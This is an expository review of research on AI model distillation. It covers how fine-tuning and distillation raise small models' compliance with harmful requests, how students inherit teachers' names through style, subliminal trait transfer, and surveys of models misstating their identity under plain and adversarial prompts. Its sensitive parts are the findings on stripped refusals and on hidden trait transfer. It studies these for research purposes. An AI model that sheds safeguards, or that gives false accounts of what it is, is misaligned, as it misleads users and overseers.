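Many developers start with a student that already refuses harmful requests, and distillation can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on the harmless requests and answers that Databricks employees had written for Dolly. In one version, the students learned only from these human answers, while in another they also learned to match the probabilities of a larger model from their own family. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful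 requests on two tests.

| Student | Test | Before training | Human answers only | Human answers and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

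Compliance rose in every row, even without a teacher. Adding the teacher raised it further in three rows and lowered it slightly in the other three. Much of the increase therefore came from further training on harmless requests, which isn't specific to distillation. A likely reason is that this training rewards the student for answering and gives it almost no practice in declining.

The loss of refusals was usually smaller when the training examples lacked the markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. When Gemma was trained with the teacher, it complied with 51.4% of the requests in SORRY-Bench if the examples had these markers and 19.2% if they didn't. Budathoki and colleagues also found that training with the markers changed the students' internal representation of refusal more. But developers have a reason to use the markers, because they also led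 to a larger improvement in the students' ordinary answers.

In some tests the teacher does seem to add to the loss. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) gave small models ambiguous questions that invited stereotyped answers. Distilled students lost more of their original refusals than did students trained on human answers to the same prompts. *DART* (2026) similarly reports that a student acquired its teacher's reasoning ability but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

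"Safety" also covers behaviours that can change in different directions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, toxicity was 20.3% for the distilled students and 17.7% for the others, while agreement with stereotypes was 10.5% and 4.9%, respectively. The distilled students were better at protecting private information and refused more often in those tests. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1's six students gave fewer harmful responses than the models they were built from, but were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content.

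### Anthropic's claim about safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy, but it gave no measurements. The experiments make the claim plausible for companies that mainly collect answers about coding and tool use, as Anthropic alleges, because Claude would rarely have reason to refuse those requests. Some safeguards are also outside the model, such as filters and account checks, and a student can't learn those from the model's text.

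But the claim is too simple as a general rule. Students of ChatGPT became more cautious when the data included its refusals. Permission from the teacher's owner doesn't affect the training, and in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, the students that lost refusals had teachers from their own model families. A company can also choose whether to add its own safety training after distillation.

An April 2026 evaluation, quoted in Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, found that Kimi K2.5 refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. This is consistent with Anthropic's view, but it doesn't show that Kimi lost Claude's refusals through distillation. Moonshot AI may never have collected them, may have removed them from the data, or may have trained Kimi to refuse less.

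## Experiments on inherited names

The simplest way for a student to inherit a name is to train on text that contains it, as when ChatGPT's refusals mentioned OpenAI.

A little of this text may be enough to change how a model describes itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 730 times in a corpus close to the one used for pre-training, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. It occurs about 1,740 times in the instruction-tuning data, which has only 0.65 billion tokens, so it is nearly 10,000 times as frequent there. A small OLMo 2 model spoke as an AI in 1.8% of sampled texts at the end of pre-training and in 31.1% after instruction tuning.

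A student model can adopt its teacher's name even from answers that never mention it, so deleting every mention of the name doesn't always prevent this.

### Training on answers without names

Ziqian Zhong showed this in a study posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. Zhong took 1,000 everyday questions from No Robots, a public dataset of requests and human-written answers, and left out the category in which a chatbot plays a role. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the questions. An automatic filter dropped about 1.2% of the examples because they mentioned a model, a developer or AI in general. The original human answers served as a control because any training on questions and answers might change what a model calls itself.

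Zhong then trained various students on each set of answers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the new one is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Suppose $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, so 25 million weights. Zhong used a rank of 8, which means that $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Together they contain 80,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many as $W$. The training was also brief. With 64 examples at a time, one pass through the data takes only 16 updates.

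Finally, Zhong asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each and with no system prompt, and had another model sort each student's 176 answers.

The clearest results came from OLMo-3-32B, a base model. Before any tuning, it identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of its answers and as Claude in 4.0%. The GPT share rose to 45.5% after training on human answers and to 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. The Claude share was 2.8% after training on human answers, 52.8% after Sonnet 4's and 54.0% after Sonnet 5's. When Zhong asked "who do you work for lol", the model trained on GPT-4o's answers named OpenAI seven times out of eight, and the one trained on Sonnet 4's named Anthropic equally often. The other three teachers had little effect on OLMo.

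GPT claims rose by 45 points after training on GPT-4o's answers, but not all of that increase can be attributed to those answers, because claims also rose by 20 points after training on the human control, text that no AI had written. Part of that rise happened because the student named some AI model more often, in 62.5% of its answers instead of 50.0%.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is firmer than the one for GPT-4o. Both differences from the human control would be too large to be chance if the 176 answers were independent, but repeated answers to the same question tend to agree. Under the most pessimistic assumption, which counts the eight answers to each question as one, the difference is still more than four standard errors for Sonnet 4 but less than two for GPT-4o. Zhong trained each student only once per set of answers, so the variation between runs is unknown, and used a recommended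 learning rate without testing others. Zhong describes the post as a proof of concept.

At least one other group has repeated the basic experiment. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, an August 2026 follow-up on LessWrong, trained three students on answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, students claimed to belong to their teacher's family 17.1 percentage points more often than after training on human answers. The pattern across students and teachers was similar to Zhong's, with a correlation of 0.83 and one clear exception. A Qwen base model trained on GPT-4o's answers became 25 points less likely to call itself GPT and more likely to call itself Qwen. The follow-up does not explain this result.

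### Which students change their names

Zhong tested nine base models and found larger effects in those with more recent training data. GPT-4o's answers made every base model more likely to claim to be GPT, except Pythia, a family trained on text from before ChatGPT. Claude's answers had a significant effect only in models from about the time of OLMo 3 onwards, and Gemini's only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The larger OLMo and Qwen models also picked up the names of Claude and GPT more readily than smaller models in the same families.

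This is what we would expect if students can take on only names that appeared in their pretraining data. But newer models are also usually more capable, so Pythia may have failed to name GPT either because its pretraining data never mentioned GPT or because it was a weaker model.

The results for ten instruction-tuned models were much less regular. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen 3.5 model changed most. NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed, and Inkling responded only to Gemini's answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS called itself GPT more often but didn't take on other names.

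GPT-OSS may not have learned anything about its name from GPT's answers, though. In the follow-up, training on human answers made both GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 use their own names much less than before, and training on AI answers caused a smaller drop. GPT-OSS may therefore have scored high relative to the human control partly because it kept a name it already used before training.

Only some Chinese models shifted strongly towards Claude or Gemini after instruction tuning. Zhong is unsure whether this is because their developers had already trained them on those models' answers, or because the other Chinese models had been trained harder to use their own names. The base versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B changed far more than the finished assistants, so later training can hide an association that the base model has. Zhong concludes that asking a model who it is gives only weak evidence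 of distillation, since the answer depends on pre-training text, shifts after light tuning, and can be trained away.

### How a way of writing could lead to a name

According to Zhong, models learn to associate a style with a name during pre-training. The web contains many conversations with AI models that people have copied and labelled. One page in Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text, contains a person's question about the merits of Claude, followed by an answer labelled "Claude". From enough pages like this, a model can learn both how Claude writes and that the author of such text is called "Claude". Fine-tuning then makes the student write that way, and when someone asks its name, the most probable continuation is the name that usually appears with that style.

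This relies on the idea that a model learns many characters and the context selects among them. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develop this idea into a broader theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that post-training picks out one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, since training should make the assistant more like that character.

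The theory helps to explain why training on insecure code can cause bad behaviour elsewhere, since such code may suggest a malicious author. Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training had included no examples of this. In this experiment a name led to a behaviour, while Zhong's showed the reverse.

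The inference can be written as a comparison of two characters:

$$\frac{P(\text{Claude}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{GPT}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{Claude})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{GPT})}\times\frac{P(\text{Claude})}{P(\text{GPT})}$$

The last fraction compares how likely each character was before the student was trained on the teacher's answers, and the fraction before it compares how well those answers fit each character. After training on human answers, OLMo-3-32B named GPT about 16 times as often as Claude. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, it named Claude more than half the time, so the style of those answers must have shifted the odds by a factor of at least 18. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the formula shows how a character that was unlikely before training can become more likely than one that was common.

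Two findings support the idea that students infer their names from familiar styles. Students usually named an older, more widely discussed model from their teacher's family rather than the teacher itself. One Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name that the filtered data couldn't have contained. Newer teachers also tended to have less effect than older ones, perhaps because GPT-5.5 no longer writes like the ChatGPT people quoted online in 2023. Sonnet 5's strong effect on OLMo is an exception.

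Pre-training may teach a model about chatbots, and later training may then teach it to speak as one. In Šekrst's experiments, 29% of the texts sampled from the base version of OLMo 2 referred to an AI in the third person. The model rarely spoke as an AI, and in 74% of the cases where it did, it had been asked to continue a story about a chatbot. In the instruction-tuned version, first-person references were almost twice as common as third-person ones. This two-step process could explain why even human-written answers made OLMo-3-32B more likely to claim to be GPT, if they taught it to answer as an assistant and ChatGPT was the assistant it had learned the most about. However, Šekrst studied models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Zhong's OLMo-3-32B was more than 20 times larger.

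### Attention as an unchosen form of prestige

Some assistants are far better known than others. Zhong counted 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in OLMo 3's pre-training text and only 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of about 950 to 1. (Counts for some other names are less reliable, since "Gemini" may be a constellation and "Claude" a painter.)

Something like prestige bias affects a model's default name, because the assistant that people write about most becomes the most probable answer. This can happen even if the student's developer neither admires ChatGPT nor chooses it as a teacher. If text from students that call themselves ChatGPT ends up on the web, later models will be trained on even more text associating assistants with that name, which is the same feedback as in the urn model.

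This is prestige bias only in a loose sense, because pre-training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its text and gives no extra weight to famous assistants. The bias comes from what people chose to write about. That is a poor guide to which models are good, since an assistant can attract attention by being first or by failing in an amusing way.

Attention also doesn't fully determine which name a model takes. ChatGPT had by far the most mentions, but 1,000 answers from Claude were enough to make OLMo call itself Claude more often than ChatGPT. GPT-5.5's answers had little effect, even though it shared a famous family name. OLMo also rarely called itself DeepSeek after training on 1,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3. This is probably less because DeepSeek's few mentions lowered its starting odds than because OLMo had seen too little of its writing to recognize it. If each answer fitted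 DeepSeek twice as well as ChatGPT, and the answers counted as independent evidence, ten of them would outweigh odds of 950 to 1 in ChatGPT's favor.

Names are therefore a biased record of developers' choices. A student can call itself ChatGPT even if no developer chose ChatGPT as its teacher, while a student of a little-known model may show no sign of that teacher. Counting the names that released models give would tend to overstate how often developers chose famous models as teachers.

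### Is it the style or the writer?

Zhong tested the role of style by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers as "caveman" speech, with sentences like "Brazil have many cities" and no headings, bold text or lists. The rewrites kept the content. Zhong then trained three instruction-tuned students on them, choosing the three that had changed most when trained on the original answers. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 still claimed to be Claude 28 points more often than after training on human answers, compared with 66 points for the unaltered text, so the content of the answers seems to matter for that model as well.

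This is good evidence that wording and layout matter, but the test changed the writer along with the style. Claude wrote the original answers and a GPT model wrote the caveman versions, so the loss of Claude's name could be due to the change of style or to some less obvious trace of the writer.

The August follow-up separates the two by having teachers imitate each other. In some runs, the researchers told the teacher which model to imitate, for instance by asking Gemini to answer as Claude would. In others, they showed the teacher three unlabelled answers from another model and asked it to continue in the same way. They did this for every pairing of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and trained three students on each set of answers, for 36 runs in all.

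The imitation worked to some extent. A classifier that could identify the writer of ordinary answers 82.1% of the time rated the imitations as 13.7 percentage points more like their target, and the students' own writing moved 10.6 points in the same direction. But students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than after training on the same teacher's normal answers, a difference well within chance. They still named the actual writer's family 17.7 points more often than students of human answers did.

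The follow-up suggests that the real writer leaves subtler traces that remain after imitation and affect the name a student gives. The imitations may also have been too weak to change the name. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still rated the student's writing as closest to the actual writer's. If a student gives the name of whichever character fits best, its writing could shift partly from Gemini's style towards Claude's without changing its answer. The researchers repeated their most successful imitation, Gemini writing like GPT-4o, with additional training runs. Students again copied the style without becoming more likely to claim GPT's name. Most of the other results come from a single run.

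DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When Gemini imitated Claude, the balance of DeepSeek's claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points with one kind of instruction and 15.9 with the other. The instruction that shifted the claims more had less effect on DeepSeek's writing style. This fits Zhong's finding that, for DeepSeek, something in the content of Claude's responses points to Claude, apart from their phrasing.

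### How this differs from subliminal learning

Zhong compares the effect to subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a second copy of the same model also favoured owls.

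Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having started with the same weights. In simplified form, suppose both start from $\theta_0$ and the teacher's special training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

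$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the text is about. If the student has different starting weights, $J$ is different too and the argument no longer applies.

In most later experiments, the effect appeared only between closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for tigers. OLMo named tigers 11.3% of the time before training and 6.2% after. Results were similarly weak for dogs and cats, and when the two models swapped roles. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that was very good at the task. A Nemotron student scored 9.5% on the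 same test, close to its control's 9.3%.

A shared start may help a lot without being strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and checked whether each student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs met this standard, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When their starting weights and the order of their pre-training data differed, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

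Names, by contrast, pass easily between unrelated families, as when OLMo came to call itself Claude. Name transfer also depends on the text the student was trained on, which plays no part in the argument about shared weights. The caveman test doesn't distinguish the two effects because, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out, paraphrasing also destroys the hidden signal in subliminal learning. Name transfer may be closer to the result in *Subliminal learning across models*, where normal-looking text carried a positive attitude towards New York City or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Unlike most sequences of numbers, ordinary prose can contain hints that any model trained on a wide range of text could pick up.

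### A new name with old opinions

If a student model that calls itself Claude had become Claude in more than name, its other behaviour should change too. Zhong checked this with the largest Qwen 3.5 model. It claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers before further training, 4.0% after training on human answers, and 40.3% after training on Claude's answers.

Zhong then asked the models 20 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, five times each. The teachers, Claude and GPT-4o, almost never asserted the Chinese government's position. Every version of Qwen asserted it significantly more often, including the one trained on Claude's answers. When asked about Taiwan, that version called it an inalienable part of China all five times, while both teachers hedged every time.

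So the student took Claude's name and apparently its tone, but not its politics. CTGT's student of DeepSeek's finance answers likewise didn't inherit its teacher's political behaviour. The training data didn't cover the sensitive subjects in either case, and Qwen's own developer had presumably trained it on them thoroughly. Under the persona selection model, one might expect a student to take on the whole character. This result could still fit that model if a student can adopt parts of a character where earlier training hadn't already firmly set its behaviour.

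Still, this result covers only one student model and one subject, and even the retrained Qwen gave a name other than Claude, or none, in most of its answers. Political answers may also be unusually hard to change. Zhong didn't check whether Qwen had moved closer to Claude in other ways, such as in its refusals or its willingness to admit mistakes. However, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* found that a system prompt naming another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, as Claude did loosen its political answers.

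### Teaching a model its own name

Developers can counter inherited names with identity data, which are training examples where the model gives its own name and maker. Vicuna needed such data early on because it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In *dummy conversation*, a copy of Vicuna's examples, a user repeatedly asks "Who are you?", and the answers vary in wording but always name Vicuna and its makers at LMSYS. A later version, built on Llama 2, also learned from ShareGPT conversations, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, so the same problem could have come up again.

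Small developers can use ready-made identity examples instead of writing their own. The *identity* dataset, published by mrfakename on Hugging Face, leaves blanks for the model's name and maker. It includes denials such as "No, I am not ChatGPT. My name is NAME", and another for Google's Bard.

The Allen Institute's Tülu assistants combined such examples with filtering. A summary of *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the Tülu 2 paper, mentions 140 fixed identity prompts and the removal of references to other models such as GPT-4. The fixed examples in *Tulu 3 Datasets* cover more than the model's name. One asks whether the assistant can replace Google, and the answer explains what the assistant can and can't do.

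The Marin Community, which develops open models, finished a much larger collection in July 2026. Its 896,422 short conversations are meant as a small part of a pre-training mixture. A Chinese model, GLM-5.2, generated the users' questions in many styles, from formal enquiries to "yo, real quick". The answers came from a fixed set of texts, which kept GLM's own name and style out of them. Some users falsely claim that the model is Gemini, and the answers correct them. Others ask whether training on data from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM makes it one of those models. The answer acknowledges the data but adds that "those sources do not determine my identity". When the developers hadn't supplied a fact, such as the model's architecture, the answer is that the information isn't known.

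The effect of identity data is hard to measure because developers rarely release two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Zhong found that two Qwen 3.5 base models already called themselves Qwen fairly often, and suspected that Alibaba had included identity data in their pre-training. The finished assistants resisted new names more than the base models did, which also suggests that training on identity data helps, although post-training changes many other things.

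The effect can wear off, however. Sixteen updates on human-written answers made GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 much less likely to give their own names, even though nothing in the data contradicted those names. A developer who adds identity examples early and then trains on other data may lose part of the benefit.

Whether a model gives an assistant's name may also depend on the conversation's format. When Šekrst ran the finished OLMo 2 assistant without the usual chat markers, the share of texts in which it spoke as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Šekrst didn't measure which name the model gave, but a model that doesn't speak as an AI is unlikely to give an assistant's name.

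Denials are also weak because they cover only the names the developer thought of. Many developers know that open models tend to call themselves ChatGPT, and *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* notes that some may train specifically against this. A student that has learned to reject "ChatGPT" can still infer from its own style that it is Claude. The name "Claude" would then partly reflect which names the developer had ruled out, so it would be weaker evidence that Claude was the teacher.

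A system prompt is a simpler way to give a model its name. Ollama's *tulu3:8b*, a version of Tülu 3 packaged for people to run on their own computers, comes with a line that states the model's name and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. But anyone who runs the model can remove or replace that line, and then the model's training again determines which name it gives.

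## Surveys of what released models call themselves

Most surveys of self-identification omit the system prompt because it can tell the model what to call itself. Researchers usually send their questions through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models run by many companies (the providers).

The largest survey so far, from August 2026, is the one in which Kimi called itself Claude. It asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What company made you?", five times in each of eight languages, which gave 320 answers per model and about 61,000 in all. GPT-4o mini extracted the name or maker from each answer. A name outside the model's official family counted as a mismatch.

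### How common wrong names are

About 60% of the 190 models gave a mismatched name at least once, but the typical model nearly always got its name right. Only about 8% of all answers were mismatches, and the median model gave one in less than 1% of its answers.

The at-least-once figure depends heavily on how often researchers ask. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $r$ each time, and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is

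$$1-(1-r)^n$$

For a model that errs three times in a thousand, this chance is 62% after 320 answers but only 15% after 56.

The 8% average is also misleading because a minority of models produced most of the mismatches. Half of the models (95) had rates below 1%, or at most three wrong names each. Together they account for at most 285 of the roughly 4,900 mismatches, so the other half produced more than 90% of them.

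An earlier survey from March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, sent 102 models 56 requests each in English and Chinese. Its summary gives the number of models that identified as a different model as 36, but its results give 38. The figure of 38 is probably right, because the results also count 64 models that always gave their official names, for a total of 102. The survey searched each model's visible reasoning as well as its answer, so it could count a model that called itself ChatGPT in its reasoning but gave no name in its answer.

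The highest rates in March were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5, 27% for StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, 23% for Inception's Mercury 2 and 16% for DeepSeek V3.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller survey, conducted in January 2026 using adversarial prompts. Of 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer.

| Survey | Models | Attempts per model | Models with a mismatch |
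|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, January 2026 | 41 | up to 20 | 27% |
| *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, March 2026 | 102 | 56 | 35% or 37% |
| The 190-model survey, August 2026 | 190 | 320 | about 60% |

These surveys don't establish a trend in either direction, although their figures seem to show the problem doubling in seven months. They tested different models and counted different things as a mismatch. The number of attempts also rose along with the share of models, and the August survey added six languages to the March survey's two.

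### Adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts measure how firmly training has fixed a model's name, rather than which name it gives when simply asked. Zheng and colleagues prompted their 11 models several more times. Six never named the right developer, two did so some of the time, and three corrected themselves when challenged. They took the persistent errors as a sign of training on a lot of text from leading models. That is plausible, but a model could also persist in a wrong name because its developer never taught it the right one.

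*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models in 90 or 120 adversarial conversations each. The strict score is the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity. It ranged from 82% for MiniMax-M2.5 to nearly zero for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. A lenient score, which also counts hedged claims and claims made in role play, reached 96% for MiniMax-M2.5.

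These rates are higher than those from plain questions. Kimi K2.5 had a strict score of 61%, compared with 39% in the March survey, and Step 3.5 Flash had 66%, compared with 27%.

The scores also fell steeply from one version to the next. Kimi's strict score dropped from 61% for K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% for 3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened their identity training, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a model that consistently gives its own name may have learned as much from other companies' models as an earlier version that was less consistent.

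Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the conversations. When Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found that it didn't consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. They describe their results as correlative, not as concrete evidence of distillation.

In January 2025, Lee and colleagues rated how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. They also used adversarial prompts to look for contradictions in what models said about their origins, and treated these as a measure of distillation. Of their sample answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-Max, one names OpenAI and the other Anthropic. But a wrong name needn't come from a teacher, since Zhong's OLMo base model sometimes called itself GPT before any tuning.

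### Who claims to be whom

In the 190-model survey, most mismatched answers named ChatGPT or Claude. Models from the same family tended to make the same claims. Kimi models mostly named Claude, for example, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models named Qwen or ChatGPT. Krishna and Jain's models mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zheng and colleagues found the following claims:

| Developer named | Models | Who actually developed them |
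|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | Allen Institute, Arcee, ByteDance, Morph, StepFun |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun, TNG |
| Anthropic | 4 | Allen Institute, ByteDance, Mistral, Prime Intellect |
| Others | 2 | Baidu (named "OpenCore AI"), ByteDance (named Alibaba Cloud) |

The counts add up to more than 11 because some models named several developers. They also contain at least one apparent mistake, since the list of 41 tested models includes nothing from Morph. Microsoft's Phi-4 named OpenAI on one attempt but isn't in the table. TNG's model is called R1T Chimera, after DeepSeek's R1, so its claim to come from DeepSeek may be partly true.

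Some models that misidentify themselves nearly always give the same wrong name, while others give many. In the 190-model survey, 95% to 100% of the wrong names given by Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. The Instruct versions of OLMo were similarly consistent in naming ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 seems to have learned that an assistant has a name, but not which one. It gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, and the most common made up less than half of them.

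Scattered claims like these are poor evidence that any particular model was the teacher. A stable claim is better evidence, but it could also come from pre-training. ChatGPT is the most likely default for a model trained on web text, as OLMo's base model showed, so pre-training alone could explain an OLMo assistant that keeps calling itself ChatGPT. Claude is a less obvious default, so Kimi's stable claim to be Claude more strongly suggests distillation, especially alongside Anthropic's allegations.

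Leading questions produce a different ranking. The August survey also asked models "Are you X?" for ten real assistants, leaving out each model's own family, and for three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. The invented names measure how often a model answers yes regardless of the name. Qwen was accepted by the most models, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama.

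Llama's result is surprising because Llama is famous and many developers have built on it. Perhaps people write about Llama mainly as something to download and train, and seldom quote conversations with it. If so, a name has to belong to a familiar chat assistant, not just be famous, for other models to call themselves by it.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested models with questions that misidentified their model family, on the reasoning that a model with a settled identity should correct the mistake. One GPT model and one Gemini model accepted being identified as Claude more readily than as anything else.

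There is also some evidence that reputation affects models' guesses. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which model had written a piece of text. They generally knew their own family, but most of their guesses were GPT or Claude, and in their reasoning they often associated those families with "advanced" models and high-quality writing. This is closer to prestige bias than a default name that comes from web frequencies, because the models referred to reputation and not just to how often a name appears. However, they were guessing a text's author, and it is an open question whether the same association affects what a model calls itself.

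### When leading models name their rivals

A wrong name does not always belong to the model's teacher. If it did, the leading developers would have been copying one another and their own imitators. In the 190-model survey, a Claude model called itself Alibaba's Qwen when asked in Chinese who had developed it, and a Claude model called itself DeepSeek-V3 when asked in Russian. An OpenAI model named Anthropic as its developer in Chinese and asked the user to call it Google Assistant in French. Google's models called themselves GPT-4o in Japanese and ChatGPT in English.

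When a model gives a different name in each language, it may be predicting which assistant would be speaking in that language. This is a simpler explanation than Anthropic deliberately choosing Qwen as a teacher for Chinese and DeepSeek for Russian, which seems unlikely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may well have trained on some text from one another's models, though, since the web is full of it. Google Assistant, an older voice assistant, would be an odd teacher for a chat model, but its name is a natural guess for what an assistant is called. Similarly, a commenter on the March survey said that models trained on text from before 2022, and then tuned without identity data, sometimes claim to be Siri or Alexa.

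The differences between languages support this explanation. Across all 190 models, mismatches were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish, but never in Chinese.

This probably has two causes. Developers may write most of their identity data in their main languages, so what the model learns about its identity carries over only weakly to other languages. That would explain Qwen2.5's pattern and the low rate in English. Also, when web text in a language mentions particular assistants, the model becomes more likely to use those names in that language, which would explain why Claude's errors in Chinese so often involve Chinese models. None of the surveys tested these explanations directly.

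Models were misidentifying themselves before the current accusations of distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, written in 2024, collected several early cases. When users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Google's Bard also answered in Chinese that Baidu, not Google, had developed it, and it gave the same answer when the user switched to English. Spark, made by the Chinese company iFlytek, named OpenAI as its developer and linked to OpenAI's site when a user asked for technical details. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name, but iFlytek denied this and said that both models had trained on similar public data.

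In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested 27 models and found identity confusion in seven (25.93%). To check whether the confused models were copies, they compared the models' outputs. Versions of the same model produced similar distributions of outputs, but the confused models' distributions differed greatly from those of other models. They concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations (confident false statements) and didn't come from reuse of another model.

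This is a good argument against rebranding, because if Spark had been ChatGPT, its outputs should have looked like ChatGPT's. It is a much weaker argument against distillation, because a student trained on a limited number of a teacher's answers still keeps many habits of its base model. In Zhong's experiments, 1,000 answers from Claude were enough to change OLMo's name, but that is too little training to be expected to make OLMo's outputs match Claude's throughout. Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain why the model produced one name and not another.

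### The right family but the wrong version

The surveys that count model families miss a common error, in which a model names the wrong version or tier. In December 2026, Variengien found this error in the latest Claude and OpenAI models. The models could express uncertainty by giving several guesses with a probability for each.

The models were also poor at judging their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Variengien suggests that models' descriptions of themselves come mainly from what people wrote about earlier models, and hardly at all from the millions of hard tasks they practised on in reinforcement learning. This would also explain why Zhong's student models tended to name an older model from the teacher's family, and why Qwen3 Coder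 Flash called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the March survey.

Even a well-trained model's knowledge of its own name seems shallow. Developers can use identity data to teach a model to say "I am Claude", but the version changes with every release, and few documents written before the model's training ended mention it. Companies normally put the version in the system prompt, which the surveys leave out.

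### What can distort a survey

Even when a survey sends no system prompt, a provider can add one without telling anyone. If that prompt names the model, the survey measures the provider's instructions instead of the model's training. The two largest surveys checked for this by counting tokens, because a provider that reports processing far more tokens than the word "hi" requires has probably added something. The August survey rejected any provider that reported more than ten tokens for such a message, which cut the models available through OpenRouter from 238 to 180. Its author ran the other ten models in the survey privately.

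The March survey excluded 25 models, including several from MiniMax, because every available provider added hidden text. One of them, MiniMax-M2.5, later had the highest score in Krishna and Jain's tests.

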